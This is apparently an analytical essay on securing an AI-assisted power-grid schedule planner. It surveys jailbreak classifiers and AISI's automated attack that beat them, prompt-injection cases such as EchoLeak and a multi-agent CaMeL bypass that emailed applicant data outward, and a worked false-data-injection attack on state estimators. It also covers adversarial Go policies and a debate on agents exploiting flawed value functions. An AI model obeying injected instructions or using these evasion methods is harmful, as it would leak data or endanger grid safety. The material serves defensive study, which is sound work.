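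| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious flaws per million red-team queries | Ordinary requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous: separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is easy to believe, but the gain in security is less certain because the last row is based on a single serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in reasonable detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts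 outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A filter can make a jailbreak less useful even when it fails to stop it. Two attacks of the kind that beat the previous system cut Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The scores fell because the model had to work through the disguise as well as the question. The gap between them suggests that a better attacker could preserve more of the model's accuracy.

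At a refusal rate of 0.05%, an API with a billion requests a day would turn away half a million of them, most presumably from innocent people. That is tolerable for a filter on questions about nerve agents, but a provider that added a similar filter for every kind of harm would soon annoy a lot of customers. In fields such as cybersecurity, innocent and harmful questions are also often the same.

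This helps explain why protection is so uneven. AISI measured the 40-fold rise in jailbreaking effort between two models using requests about biological misuse, one of the best-defended fields. Jailbreaking the first model took 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the second took over seven hours of expert work and a new attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives jailbreaking times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Choosing a more capable model does not help much either. AISI found that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models in data from a public attack contest, and it credits the improvement mainly to the effort developers put into safeguards.

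### Watching the whole account

A classifier that judges each exchange separately lets an attacker keep trying indefinitely. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated attack that beat both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 in early 2026. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. Developing the attack took months, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The OpenAI accounts were exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, so many blocked requests would probably have ended the attempt early, so AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

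Alignment researchers discussed how good this monitoring has to be in an online exchange in 2023. One argued that making models and monitors harder to fool would help prevent catastrophic misuse. Another agreed but thought that a provider could manage with the robustness that models already had. This second researcher proposed removing most biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology model only to customers who had proved their identity. Several automated monitors would score every request, and people would read the most suspicious 0.01% to 1%.

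Monitoring relies on bioterrorists needing a lot of help. Suppose a plot takes 100 requests and monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of escaping every time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the provider would catch about 99.4% of attackers.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is sensitive to what goes into it.

| Assumption | Attackers caught |
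| --- | --- |
| 100 requests, 5% chance of catching each | 99.4% |
| Only 30 requests needed | 78.5% |
| Only 10 requests needed | 40% |
| One attacker in ten is invisible to the monitors, but the average is still 5% | 90% |
| Practice has cut the chance per request to 1% | 63% |

The plan's author accepted that a few very good answers might be enough for some plots, but thought this less likely. The assumption that each request is detected independently is a bigger worry, because an attacker who finds a disguise that works will use it for all 100 requests. In the fourth row, the average detection rate is the same, but about 17 times as many attackers escape.

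The plan is meant to stop attackers from practising by hiding which of their requests raised an alarm until the provider bans them. Ordinary classifiers conflict with this because they block a bad answer immediately, which shows the attacker that the disguise failed. A provider can get some of the benefits of both approaches by running a blocking classifier and a second, silent monitor that attackers can't test against. The silent monitor lets individual harmful answers through, so it suits harms that require many answers.

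The 99.4% figure also holds only if a banned attacker can't return under a new name. An attacker making 100 requests would trigger about five alarms on average, so if the only penalty for an alarm is a banned account, about six accounts are enough. Under the plan, alarms were also meant to lead to criminal investigations, which an attacker can't escape by signing up with a new email address.

If 200 attackers try, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%. Under the plan, the provider would tighten monitoring or close the biology model once more than three serious investigations were open. The chance that at least one of the first four attackers escapes is only 2.4%. But this works only if attackers arrive one after another and the provider notices quickly. If all 200 started in the same week, they would finish before the investigations were complete.

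The main reply in the exchange was that automated monitors themselves need to be robust. Having people read every request instead would cost $6.25 to $18.75 of each customer's $20 monthly subscription, depending on wages, assuming 15 seconds per request and 300 requests a month. An automated monitor that safely excluded 99% of requests from human review would cut that cost by 99%, as long as attackers could not make their requests look safe. The plan's author answered that 5% detection was a low bar. The critic agreed that models of the time could probably meet it, but expected new attacks to make that harder.

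AISI's later result shows that an attacker with enough practice can defeat a strong classifier, as the critic feared. But the attacker needed hundreds of thousands of requests, and the plan was designed to stop anyone from making that many. On this evidence, a provider that already has a decent classifier should probably spend money on enforcing bans and linking accounts that belong to the same person before buying a slightly better classifier.

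Cybercrime needs a different target. Thousands of people already hack for a living, and the main danger is that AI makes their work cheaper. The plan's author guessed that a provider could keep the damage below $100 million by answering no more than about 100,000 criminal requests. The provider would have to estimate how many such requests it is answering, but would not have to catch every criminal.

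False alarms make account monitoring expensive. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, an innocent customer who makes 300 requests a month has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once that month. A provider therefore can't ban people automatically after a single alarm, and people have to read the flagged exchanges. At a billion requests a day, they would have a million exchanges to read, which at 15 seconds each would take about 520 people working eight-hour days. The 2023 plan was for a specialised biology model, which would get much less traffic.

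The provider also has to keep the conversations. Forrester reports that Anthropic retains all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, and warns that data kept for safety monitoring could become visible to the government. A hospital or law firm may reasonably decide not to use the product for this reason.

### Fixing jailbreaks and paying people to report them

When someone publishes a jailbreak, a provider can add it to a classifier's training data without changing the main model. Speed matters because attackers share what works. A jailbreak can keep working long after it is published if nobody follows up, as an old one did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the building blocks that worked on the weaker models came from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about 15 minutes.

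Blocking an attack's published wording is easier than blocking reworded versions of it. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked the published wording already, so they rewrote known attacks, and many still worked. Their comparison of two Grok versions suggests that a fix can work in one field without helping in others. Expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer version did no better in the other four fields. A provider should test each fix on new variants written by someone who has not seen the fix.

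Bug bounties like those Microsoft and Apple pay are cheap compared with a permanent red team of the same size, and Anthropic used one to test its classifiers. But a bounty programme that turns up few flaws is weak evidence of safety, since experts from outside the programme broke the two-classifier system.

Many people who could report a jailbreak may also decide not to. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI head Gleave and co-authors, points out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use. Legal protection for security researchers may not cover it, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their normal reporting channels. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that companies dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable and do not promise to act. A written promise not to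 sue and a deadline for replying would cost a provider very little.

### Fine-tuning and copying

Fine-tuning a model on examples that customers upload can weaken its refusals. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found this weakness in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of DeepSeek R1, more than a year after researchers had demonstrated it on GPT-4. Those models are old, but AISI still lists fine-tuning among the kinds of access that create weaknesses a provider will struggle to fix.

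A provider that offers fine-tuning can screen the uploaded examples, test the fine-tuned model and monitor it with its own classifiers. The classifiers matter most, since the customer's training does not alter them. But a customer might teach the model something that the classifiers don't know and so can't recognise as dangerous, a problem identified in the 2023 exchange. The monitoring plan's author suggested offering fine-tuning of powerful models only under large corporate contracts. That would shut out small teams with good reasons to fine-tune, possibly including the researchers who fine-tuned an OpenAI model to help utilities choose which power lines to shut off.

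In distillation, a rival copies some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The rival can then leave out the safeguards. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sends prompts that look like distillation to Opus 4.8, so a copier whose prompts are flagged learns from the weaker model. Any one of these prompts can look like ordinary homework or programming, so detection has to rely largely on volume and repetition. A copier can spread the work over many accounts, which is another reason to link accounts that belong together. There is little public evidence on how often such detection succeeds, and a provider should not count on detection to keep a dangerous ability exclusive for long.

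### Once the weights are public

All these controls require the provider to run the model. AISI notes that anyone who downloads the weights can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off the classifiers, and that the developer can't patch downloaded copies. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) conclude that access controls fail as abilities spread, because a restricted model can leak or someone else can build an equally capable one. They want defenders to develop AI attackers in controlled settings to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Their argument is strong against relying on API safeguards forever, but weaker against using them to gain time.

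Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few protections that stay with the weights. AISI sees early signs that this can keep a model from learning some harmful skills while preserving useful ones, though it is unclear how precisely developers can target the harmful skills. Filtering is more promising for biology than for hacking because, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, a model that can reason about software in general can work out attacks it has never read about.

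For hacking, then, API safeguards mostly delay attackers until open-weight models catch up. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Going by the median repair times in the Marine Corps study, phone makers could release a fix within four to seven months, but makers of industrial control systems would need most or all of that time to produce one, and plants would still have to install it.

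## Choosing defences for a single-principal planner

Vetting customers, training a model to refuse and screening its answers add little to the security of the utility's planner. Its few dozen users have no reason to jailbreak it, and a filter trained to spot questions about nerve agents will pass a forged maintenance request. The utility gets more for its money by protecting the planner's inputs and limiting what its schedules can do. Protecting the inputs comes first, because a planner that works perfectly can still turn a false line rating into a dangerous schedule.

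### False readings that agree with each other

Grid operators have always had to cope with faulty meters, so they install more meters than they strictly need. A program called a state estimator works out which condition of the grid best fits all the readings, and a reading that disagrees sharply with the others sets off an alarm. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed how an attacker can change the readings without setting off the alarm.

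They used a simplified model of the grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, and x is the grid's state, the list of unknown quantities that describe its condition. H is a table of numbers, determined by the network's layout and electrical properties, that converts any state into the readings it should produce. The last term, e, is the small measurement errors. The estimator picks the state x̂ that best fits the readings. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those x̂ should produce. The alarm goes off when the residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) passes a threshold.

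Suppose an attacker adds a list of changes, a, to the readings, and chooses a = Hc for some c. The readings become

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

Uncompromised meters would give exactly these readings if the state were x + c. The estimate therefore moves by c, while the residual stays the same, because (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the false readings pass any threshold that the original readings pass.

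For example, two identical parallel lines each carry x megawatts. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the total, so H = (1, 1, 2). If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate of x is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6. The true flow is 50 megawatts per line, and the alarm threshold is 5.

| Situation | Readings (MW) | Estimate of x | Length of residual | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
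| Honest meters | 51, 49, 100 | 50 | 1.4 | No |
| Attacker lowers the first meter by 20 | 31, 49, 100 | 46.7 | 17.2 | Yes |
| Attacker adds Hc, with c = −20 | 31, 29, 60 | 30 | 1.4 | No |
| Attacker tries the same but can't alter the third meter | 31, 29, 100 | 43.3 | 23.1 | Yes |

Given the readings in the third row, the planner would overestimate each line's spare capacity by 20 megawatts and might schedule more power onto both lines.

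Securing the third meter defeats the attack. To stay hidden, the attacker has to change that meter's reading by 2c. If the реading can't be changed, c must be zero and the attack can't move the estimate. Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can still hide a small error within the alarm's normal tolerance, but in this example that moves the estimate by only about 1.4 megawatts.

One secure meter is enough here because there is only one unknown. In general, ruling out every hidden attack takes at least as many secure meters as there are unknowns, and they have to be in the right places. Liu and colleagues tested a standard network with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker needed to control only 10 meters to set one chosen quantity to a false value. Protecting that whole network would take about 300 secure meters. Protecting only a chosen part of the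 state costs less, and *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) addresses how to find the cheapest set of meters that does this. A utility could start with the lines whose overload would do the most damage.

The attack is harder in practice than in theory. The attacker has to know H, which normally only the control centre has, and H changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance. Many meters are inside guarded substations, and an experienced operator may notice that something looks wrong. The simplified model also becomes less accurate on large grids, although later researchers found a version of the attack that works on the full model and requires less knowledge.

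Installing the planner reduces one of these obstacles. The planner needs the current layout, the planned outages and the latest readings to draw up a schedule, so an intruder who gets into its database finds most of what the attack requires in one place. Readings from the secured meters should therefore reach whatever checks the schedule without passing through that database.

### Text that gives orders

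The residual alarm works because physical laws relate the readings to one another. No similar laws constrain what a contractor's email says, and the email can also contain instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that companies provide to their own staff. One carefully written email from an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past both Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and its removal of suspicious links.

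A utility's equivalents are outage requests, fault reports and equipment logs. An outsider can put text in a log by trying to log in under a made-up user name. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents that manage computer networks will operate a tool when the only authorisation for it appears in a ticket, log or manual. According to *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), blunt injected commands now mostly fail against the kind of model that companies use in production. A planner's owner has more reason to worry about attackers who adjust their wording until something works.

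In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built such an attacker. A language model writes an injection, is given the number of times it succeeded, and tries to improve it over six rounds. The model has no access to the target's internals and isn't told which defence is in place. The table gives results for seven of the set-ups they tested on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model on which the differences are easy to see.

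| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed with no attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | A classifier removes suspicious text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A model deletes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Tool use must fit a policy based on the user's request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
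| DRIFT | Tool use must fit a plan, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Sensitive values must trace back to the user | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't choose actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard let through more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks, though a buyer who saw only the results for the fixed attack might choose it. Defences that restrict what the agent can do held up much better than those that look for suspicious text. CaMeL was the strongest, with adaptive attacks succeeding at most 1.8% of the time on any of the five models, but it also reduced the agent's usefulness the most. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it cut the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 38.6%. ROPE looks like the best trade-off in the table between security and usefulness, though four of the six people who built AutoDojo also helped design ROPE.

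Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed less often when users give specific instructions, a precaution that takes almost no effort. With no defence in place, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 79.2% of the time when the agent had to take its actions from the text it read, for example when a user asked it to do everything on a to-do list. The rate was 32.3% when the user named the action and all its details. "List the line, start time and end time in each request" is therefore a safer instruction for the planner than "Deal with today's outage requests".

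### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds on an idea of Willison's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program. A quarantined model reads any untrusted text, which the planning model never sees, but it has no tools and can only return values to the program. A separate interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the owner's security rules before each tool call.

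Suppose an engineer asks for tomorrow's schedule. The planning model writes a program that fetches each outage request, has the quarantined model extract the line and the dates, and passes them to the scheduling software. If a request contains an order to open a breaker, the order doesn't change the steps, because the planning model finished writing the program before anything read the request.

The request can still contain false information. If the contractor's email adds that the neighbouring line is also unavailable, the quarantined model may return two lines instead of one, and the program will use both. This is false data injection through text, and as with false meter readings, the remedy is to check the data against something the attacker can't alter. For instance, the utility could accept an outage only for equipment named in the contractor's work order, which the utility wrote itself.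 CaMeL's interpreter is a convenient place to enforce this rule because it records which values came from the email.

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, as they do at California's grid operator. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both followed their programs. But the agent in charge put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

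In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channel. The attacks did not adapt, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so these figures are better evidence about the design than about how it would fare against a determined attacker. The defences reduced usefulness less for better models. On a set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two.

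CaMeL's record of where values came from also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that sets a flag to "true" and changes it to "false" only if a secret number is low. When the number is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, yet anyone who sees that the flag is still "true" learns that the number is high. Garby and colleagues built a replacement with a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps. On a set of banking tasks, an agent built this way was about as useful as CaMeL with its security rules switched off, and switching them on halved CaMeL's usefulness. The new agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

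Buyers should be wary of products that merely resemble CaMeL. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version on agents that type commands into a computer and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. An adapted version of Progent did no better, and it cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. These results apply only to the adaptations, but a utility would probably be buying a vendor's adaptation rather than the full system. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL itself significantly slower than lighter defences, mainly because it has to write whole programs, but the delay matters little for a schedule the planner draws up overnight.

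The loss of usefulness should matter less to the utility than these figures suggest. A general assistant has to write a new program for every request, often without having seen what its tools will return. The planner does much the same job every day, so engineers could write its program once, review it line by line and stop the model from changing it. The quarantined model would still read the requests, but the utility would no longer need a model to plan the steps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes replacing CaMeL's version of Python with a language that allows only simple conditions and loops with a fixed limit, which would make the program easier to review. Most of the published tests cover banking, travel and office work, so the utility would have to measure the loss on its own tasks. Even so, a fixed program looks like a better purchase than another classifier for suspicious text.

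### Whether a better planner would need less protection

Capability alone may not enable a planner to see through false inputs. The board game Go offers a fair test, because Go programs have been far stronger than people for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, using an opponent trained only to beat it. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it lost to human amateurs.

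The opponent gets KataGo to form a group of stones in a closed loop, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to save. Human experts learned to win the same way. KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The table includes the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, because it plays better when it examines more.

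| Defence | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more training (May 2024) | Uses a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
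| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of neural network | Uses a loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended programs nearly always beat the attacks they had trained against, but lost to new versions that a person could handle almost as easily. New attackers also took little computing power to train. One that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat. Giving the defended program more thinking time cut that attacker's wins to 4%, but did not stop some of the others. These results come from 2024 and earlier, and a later program may be more robust. They still show that great skill at a task does not guarantee robustness, even when the task is beating an opponent.

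The attackers in Tseng et al. had unlimited query access to the target's neural network. The utility can block such access to its own model, unless it uses one that anyone can rent or download.

The Go results also suggest that a checker can be much less capable than the planner it checks, provided it does not share the planner's blind spots. A novice could learn to avoid KataGo's blunders after a short explanation.

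### Where the official guidance would put the planner

CISA and ASD's ACSC, with seven partner agencies, organise part of their December 2025 guidance around the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial organisation's computers into levels by how close they are to the machinery.

| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI in the guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors and other field devices | Supplying data to train predictive models |
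| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens for one process | Spotting early signs of faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Forecasting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, possibly using data exported from below |

The planner does not fit a single level of this scheme, because it advises control-room staff, which is level 3 work, but reads text with a language model, which the agencies expect to find at levels 4 and 5. The utility could solve this by splitting the planner in two. A language model on the business network would turn outage requests into a plain list of lines and dates. Conventional scheduling software closer to the control room would then work from that list and from readings that the language model never handles.

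The agencies prefer that the industrial network push data outwards. A machine inside the network sends copies of the readings to a storage area outside, where the planner collects them, and nothing outside can open a connection inwards. This protects the controllers from an intruder who has taken over the planner, but it does not stop false readings from reaching the planner.

The finished schedule also has to get back in, and that return path deserves the closest inspection. A file that can contain only line names, times and output levels, and that an engineer has to import, gives an intruder far fewer options than a live connection.

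The agencies also want owners to set safe operating bounds and decide in advance when to stop using the AI. A checking program might reject any schedule that exceeds a generator's rated output, like the checker around Chehade and Zhu's model for choosing which lines to shut off. If the planner's schedules fall below a set standard, the utility should return to ordinary automation or manual control. That works only if the older software still runs and staff can use it, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. A utility should therefore draw up some real schedules without the planner, perhaps one day a month, and count the staff time as part of the planner's cost.

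The agencies say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, mainly because a model can produce a plausible falsehood and present it to an operator as fact. Research on injected text adds a second reason, that an outsider may be able to choose the falsehood. The agencies' guidance is voluntary and does not rule out using a language model to help prepare a schedule, but they advise owners to ask first whether an established tool would do the job. Such a tool would handle much of the planner's work, because utilities scheduled power stations with conventional software long before language models existed.

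### Interlocks that do not share the planner's mistakes

An interlock is useful only if it still works when the planner is wrong. As a made-up example, suppose the planner proposes a dangerous action once every 100 days and the interlock fails to block one in 1,000 of them. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through about once in 270 years.

Now suppose that one in ten dangerous proposals comes from a false reading that the interlock also relies on. The interlock lets all of those through, so a dangerous action happens about once every 2.7 years. Buying an interlock a thousand times more reliable would make almost no difference, because nearly all the failures come from the shared reading. Giving the interlock its own meter would prevent those failures.

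The same reasoning applies to anything else the planner and the interlock share. An interlock that looks up line ratings in the planner's database will accept a forged rating. One that checks schedules with the same power-flow software will repeat that software's errors, including any introduced by a program like fast16. If they share a network, an intruder may be able to reprogram both, and the attack on the Saudi safety controllers showed that some intruders will try. A good interlock for an overloaded line is therefore simple. It measures the current with its own sensor, compares it with a setting that staff can change only at the substation, and accepts no messages from the planner.

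Interlocks block only actions that are dangerous by themselves, so a schedule that stays within every limit but wastes money will pass. Disconnecting equipment is also not always safe on a power grid, because when a line is disconnected, its power moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them. Where possible, an interlock should refuse the planner's change and leave the grid as it was. Otherwise, an attacker who learns what triggers an automatic disconnection may be able to use the interlock to cause an outage.

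### What an engineer's approval is worth

The agencies recommend human approval for any AI that actively controls equipment, but its value depends on how much time the engineers have and what they can see. In the earlier example of a forged line rating, the engineer was the last of four obstacles and caught half of the bad schedules, so about 6% of attacks succeeded. That rate rises to 12.5% if the engineer approves everything and falls to about 1.3% if the engineer catches nine bad schedules out of ten.

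Time pressure makes human approval less useful. The AI agents at California's grid operator check roughly 500 outage requests every night. A person would need over eight hours to spend one minute on each, so staff can look closely at only some of them. Reviewers also become less careful when errors are rare. If one schedule in 1,000 is bad, an engineer will review on average 999 good ones for each bad one, and most people would stop looking hard long before then. The agencies also warn that false alarms from an AI system can distract operators and lead them into further mistakes.

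An engineer with plenty of time can still fail if the data are old or false. In the tampered example with two parallel lines, the screen would show 30 megawatts on each, and a conscientious engineer would approve a schedule that added more. The same failure can happen without an attack. Liu and colleagues note that the blackout of August 2003 hit an area of North America with about 50 million people. The official investigation found that alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed that afternoon, and that control-room staff did not realise for more than an hour that their screens had stopped warning them of new problems. In a disputed military case, Newsweek (November 2026) cites US officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Palantir, whose software helped select targets, says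 there is no evidence that it was at fault.

Approval works better when the engineer has a source of information that the planner does not use. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors, or with their own eyes and ears. The utility could show readings from its secured meters next to the planner's figures, with the age of each reading. The screen could also highlight changes from the previous day's schedule, so that the engineer can spend the available minutes on those few lines.

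The utility also has to decide what happens when nobody has time to review a schedule. If the planner's version takes effect automatically, an attacker only has to keep the control room busy, much as the intruders in Ukraine flooded a call centre with fake calls. A safer rule is to let an unapproved schedule expire and run the one from the conventional software. The conventional schedule may cost more in fuel that day, but it does not depend on anything the planner has read.

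## The planner's own search as a source of failures

The utility's planner can produce bad schedules even when nobody is attacking it or falsifying its data, because it keeps the candidate schedule with the highest score, even if that score is wrong. The scores come from a program called the evaluator.

### How picking the best score picks out errors

Suppose the planner compares N equally good schedules, and the evaluator's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the schedule with the largest error in its favour. That error averages about 1.5s for 10 schedules, 3.2s for 1,000 and 4.9s for 1,000,000. If s is $10,000, the best-looking of 1,000 schedules will seem about $32,000 cheaper than it is.

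In this case, the utility's only loss is an inaccurate forecast, because the other schedules were no better. When true values differ, searching also tends to find a better schedule. Suppose the true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation t. On average, a share s²/(s² + t²) of the winner's lead over the average score is error, and the rest is real. The last two columns of the table assume that true values vary as much as the errors do (t = s).

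| Schedules compared | Overrating if all are equally good | Overrating if t = s | Real gain over an average schedule if t = s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5s | 1.1s | 1.1s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 2.3s | 2.3s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s | 3.4s | 3.4s |

Under these assumptions, a longer search finds a better schedule on average, but the planner overestimates the improvement. If the standard deviation of the schedules' true values is three times that of the planner's errors, error accounts for only a tenth of the chosen schedule's estimated lead on average.

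A longer search can be harmful when the evaluator's errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, meaning that huge errors are more common. Suppose one schedule in 10,000 triggers a fault in the evaluator that hides an overloaded line and makes the schedule look cheaper than any sound one. A planner that compares 10 schedules has a 0.1% chance of including such a schedule, and one that compares 1,000 has a chance of about 10%. A planner that compares a million will include about a hundred and almost certainly choose one of them. This kind of fault is plausible on a power grid because safety margins cost money, so an evaluator that leaves out a limit will often give better scores to schedules that break it.

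Real schedules also resemble one another, so the errors in their scores are not independent. An error that adds the same amount to every score does not change which schedule the planner chooses. A million small variations on yesterday's schedule therefore give the search fewer errors to exploit than a million very different schedules would.

### The 2023 debate

In the LessWrong discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one contributor could not see where the pressure on a system without public users would come from. Another replied that the adversary is the agent's own planning module. In the agent they described, a value function rates outcomes and the planning module looks for actions that lead to high ratings. If the value function gives some bad outcomes very high ratings, the planning module will tend to find them.

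An agent can cause harm without any intent to do so. Another participant compared this to a tabletop game whose players discover that the rules let them make enormous explosions from bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion. The players have nothing against the person running the game, but they ruin every battle that person planned.

An objector replied that the planning module is a tool the agent uses for its own purposes, and that a reflective agent, one that makes decisions about how it plans, has no reason to look for inputs that fool it. On this view, people don't consider every possible plan and choose the one that excites them most. They build on methods that have worked before, and they would not pay somebody to write the most convincing-looking plan. A third participant added that people manage without perfectly robust values, and that ChatGPT did not steer itself towards the prompts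 that broke it.

The two sides tested their views on an imaginary agent trained to make diamonds. Its value function gives equal credit to "Liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make. The respondent expected an intelligent agent to notice that it could score far more by making Liemonds. The objector expected it to keep making diamonds, because training had rewarded the steps that lead to diamonds and never a search for loopholes. In the objector's view, a value function helps shape what an agent wants during training, but the agent does not want a high score for its own sake.

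The failure the respondent predicted does not require agents to deceive themselves. An agent that wants a million dollars would reject a plan to tamper with its own memory, because it can foresee that this would leave it without the money. But if its value function rates counterfeit notes as highly as real ones, the agent can knowingly print a million counterfeit dollars and be satisfied with the result.

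They made more progress once they specified how an agent chooses. One design considers possible courses of events, h, and picks each with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Z

Here U(h) is the value the agent assigns to h, Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and T controls how strongly the agent favours high values. When T is small, the agent nearly always picks an h whose value is close to the highest. Both sides agreed that this agent would need a robust U. The objector thought this was a fragile and wasteful way to plan and that competent agents would avoid it, while the respondent pointed to special cases in which the calculation is efficient.

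They still disagreed about an agent whose habits come from training against a critic, a model that scores its actions. The respondent argued that if the critic overvalues blue diamonds, the agent will learn to favour blue and may later paint its diamonds blue. The objector answered that the critic had shaped the agent's habits, but that the agent did not consult the critic when it acted.

The point they agreed on matters most for the utility, because conventional scheduling software searches for the cheapest schedule that satisfies its constraints without checking whether a surprisingly low cost is realistic. A planner built around such software therefore needs either a robust evaluator or protection against the evaluator's mistakes. The objector's case applies better to a language model that proposes a handful of schedules resembling those it has learned from. The respondent had exempted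 language models from the argument because they had no planning module, but developers now train them heavily on automatically scored tasks, so the dispute about critics applies to them too.

### Why a weak helper can matter more than a weak planner

FAR.AI claims that weaknesses in helper models are the larger risk because the same mechanism operates earlier, during training. When a helper's scores are used to train the main system, the training partly rewards that system for exploiting the helper's mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates this risk for five ways of training or checking an AI system, based on FAR.AI's judgement rather than measurements.

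| Method | How it works | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned reward model | A helper that predicts human approval scores the system's outputs | Medium | High | High |
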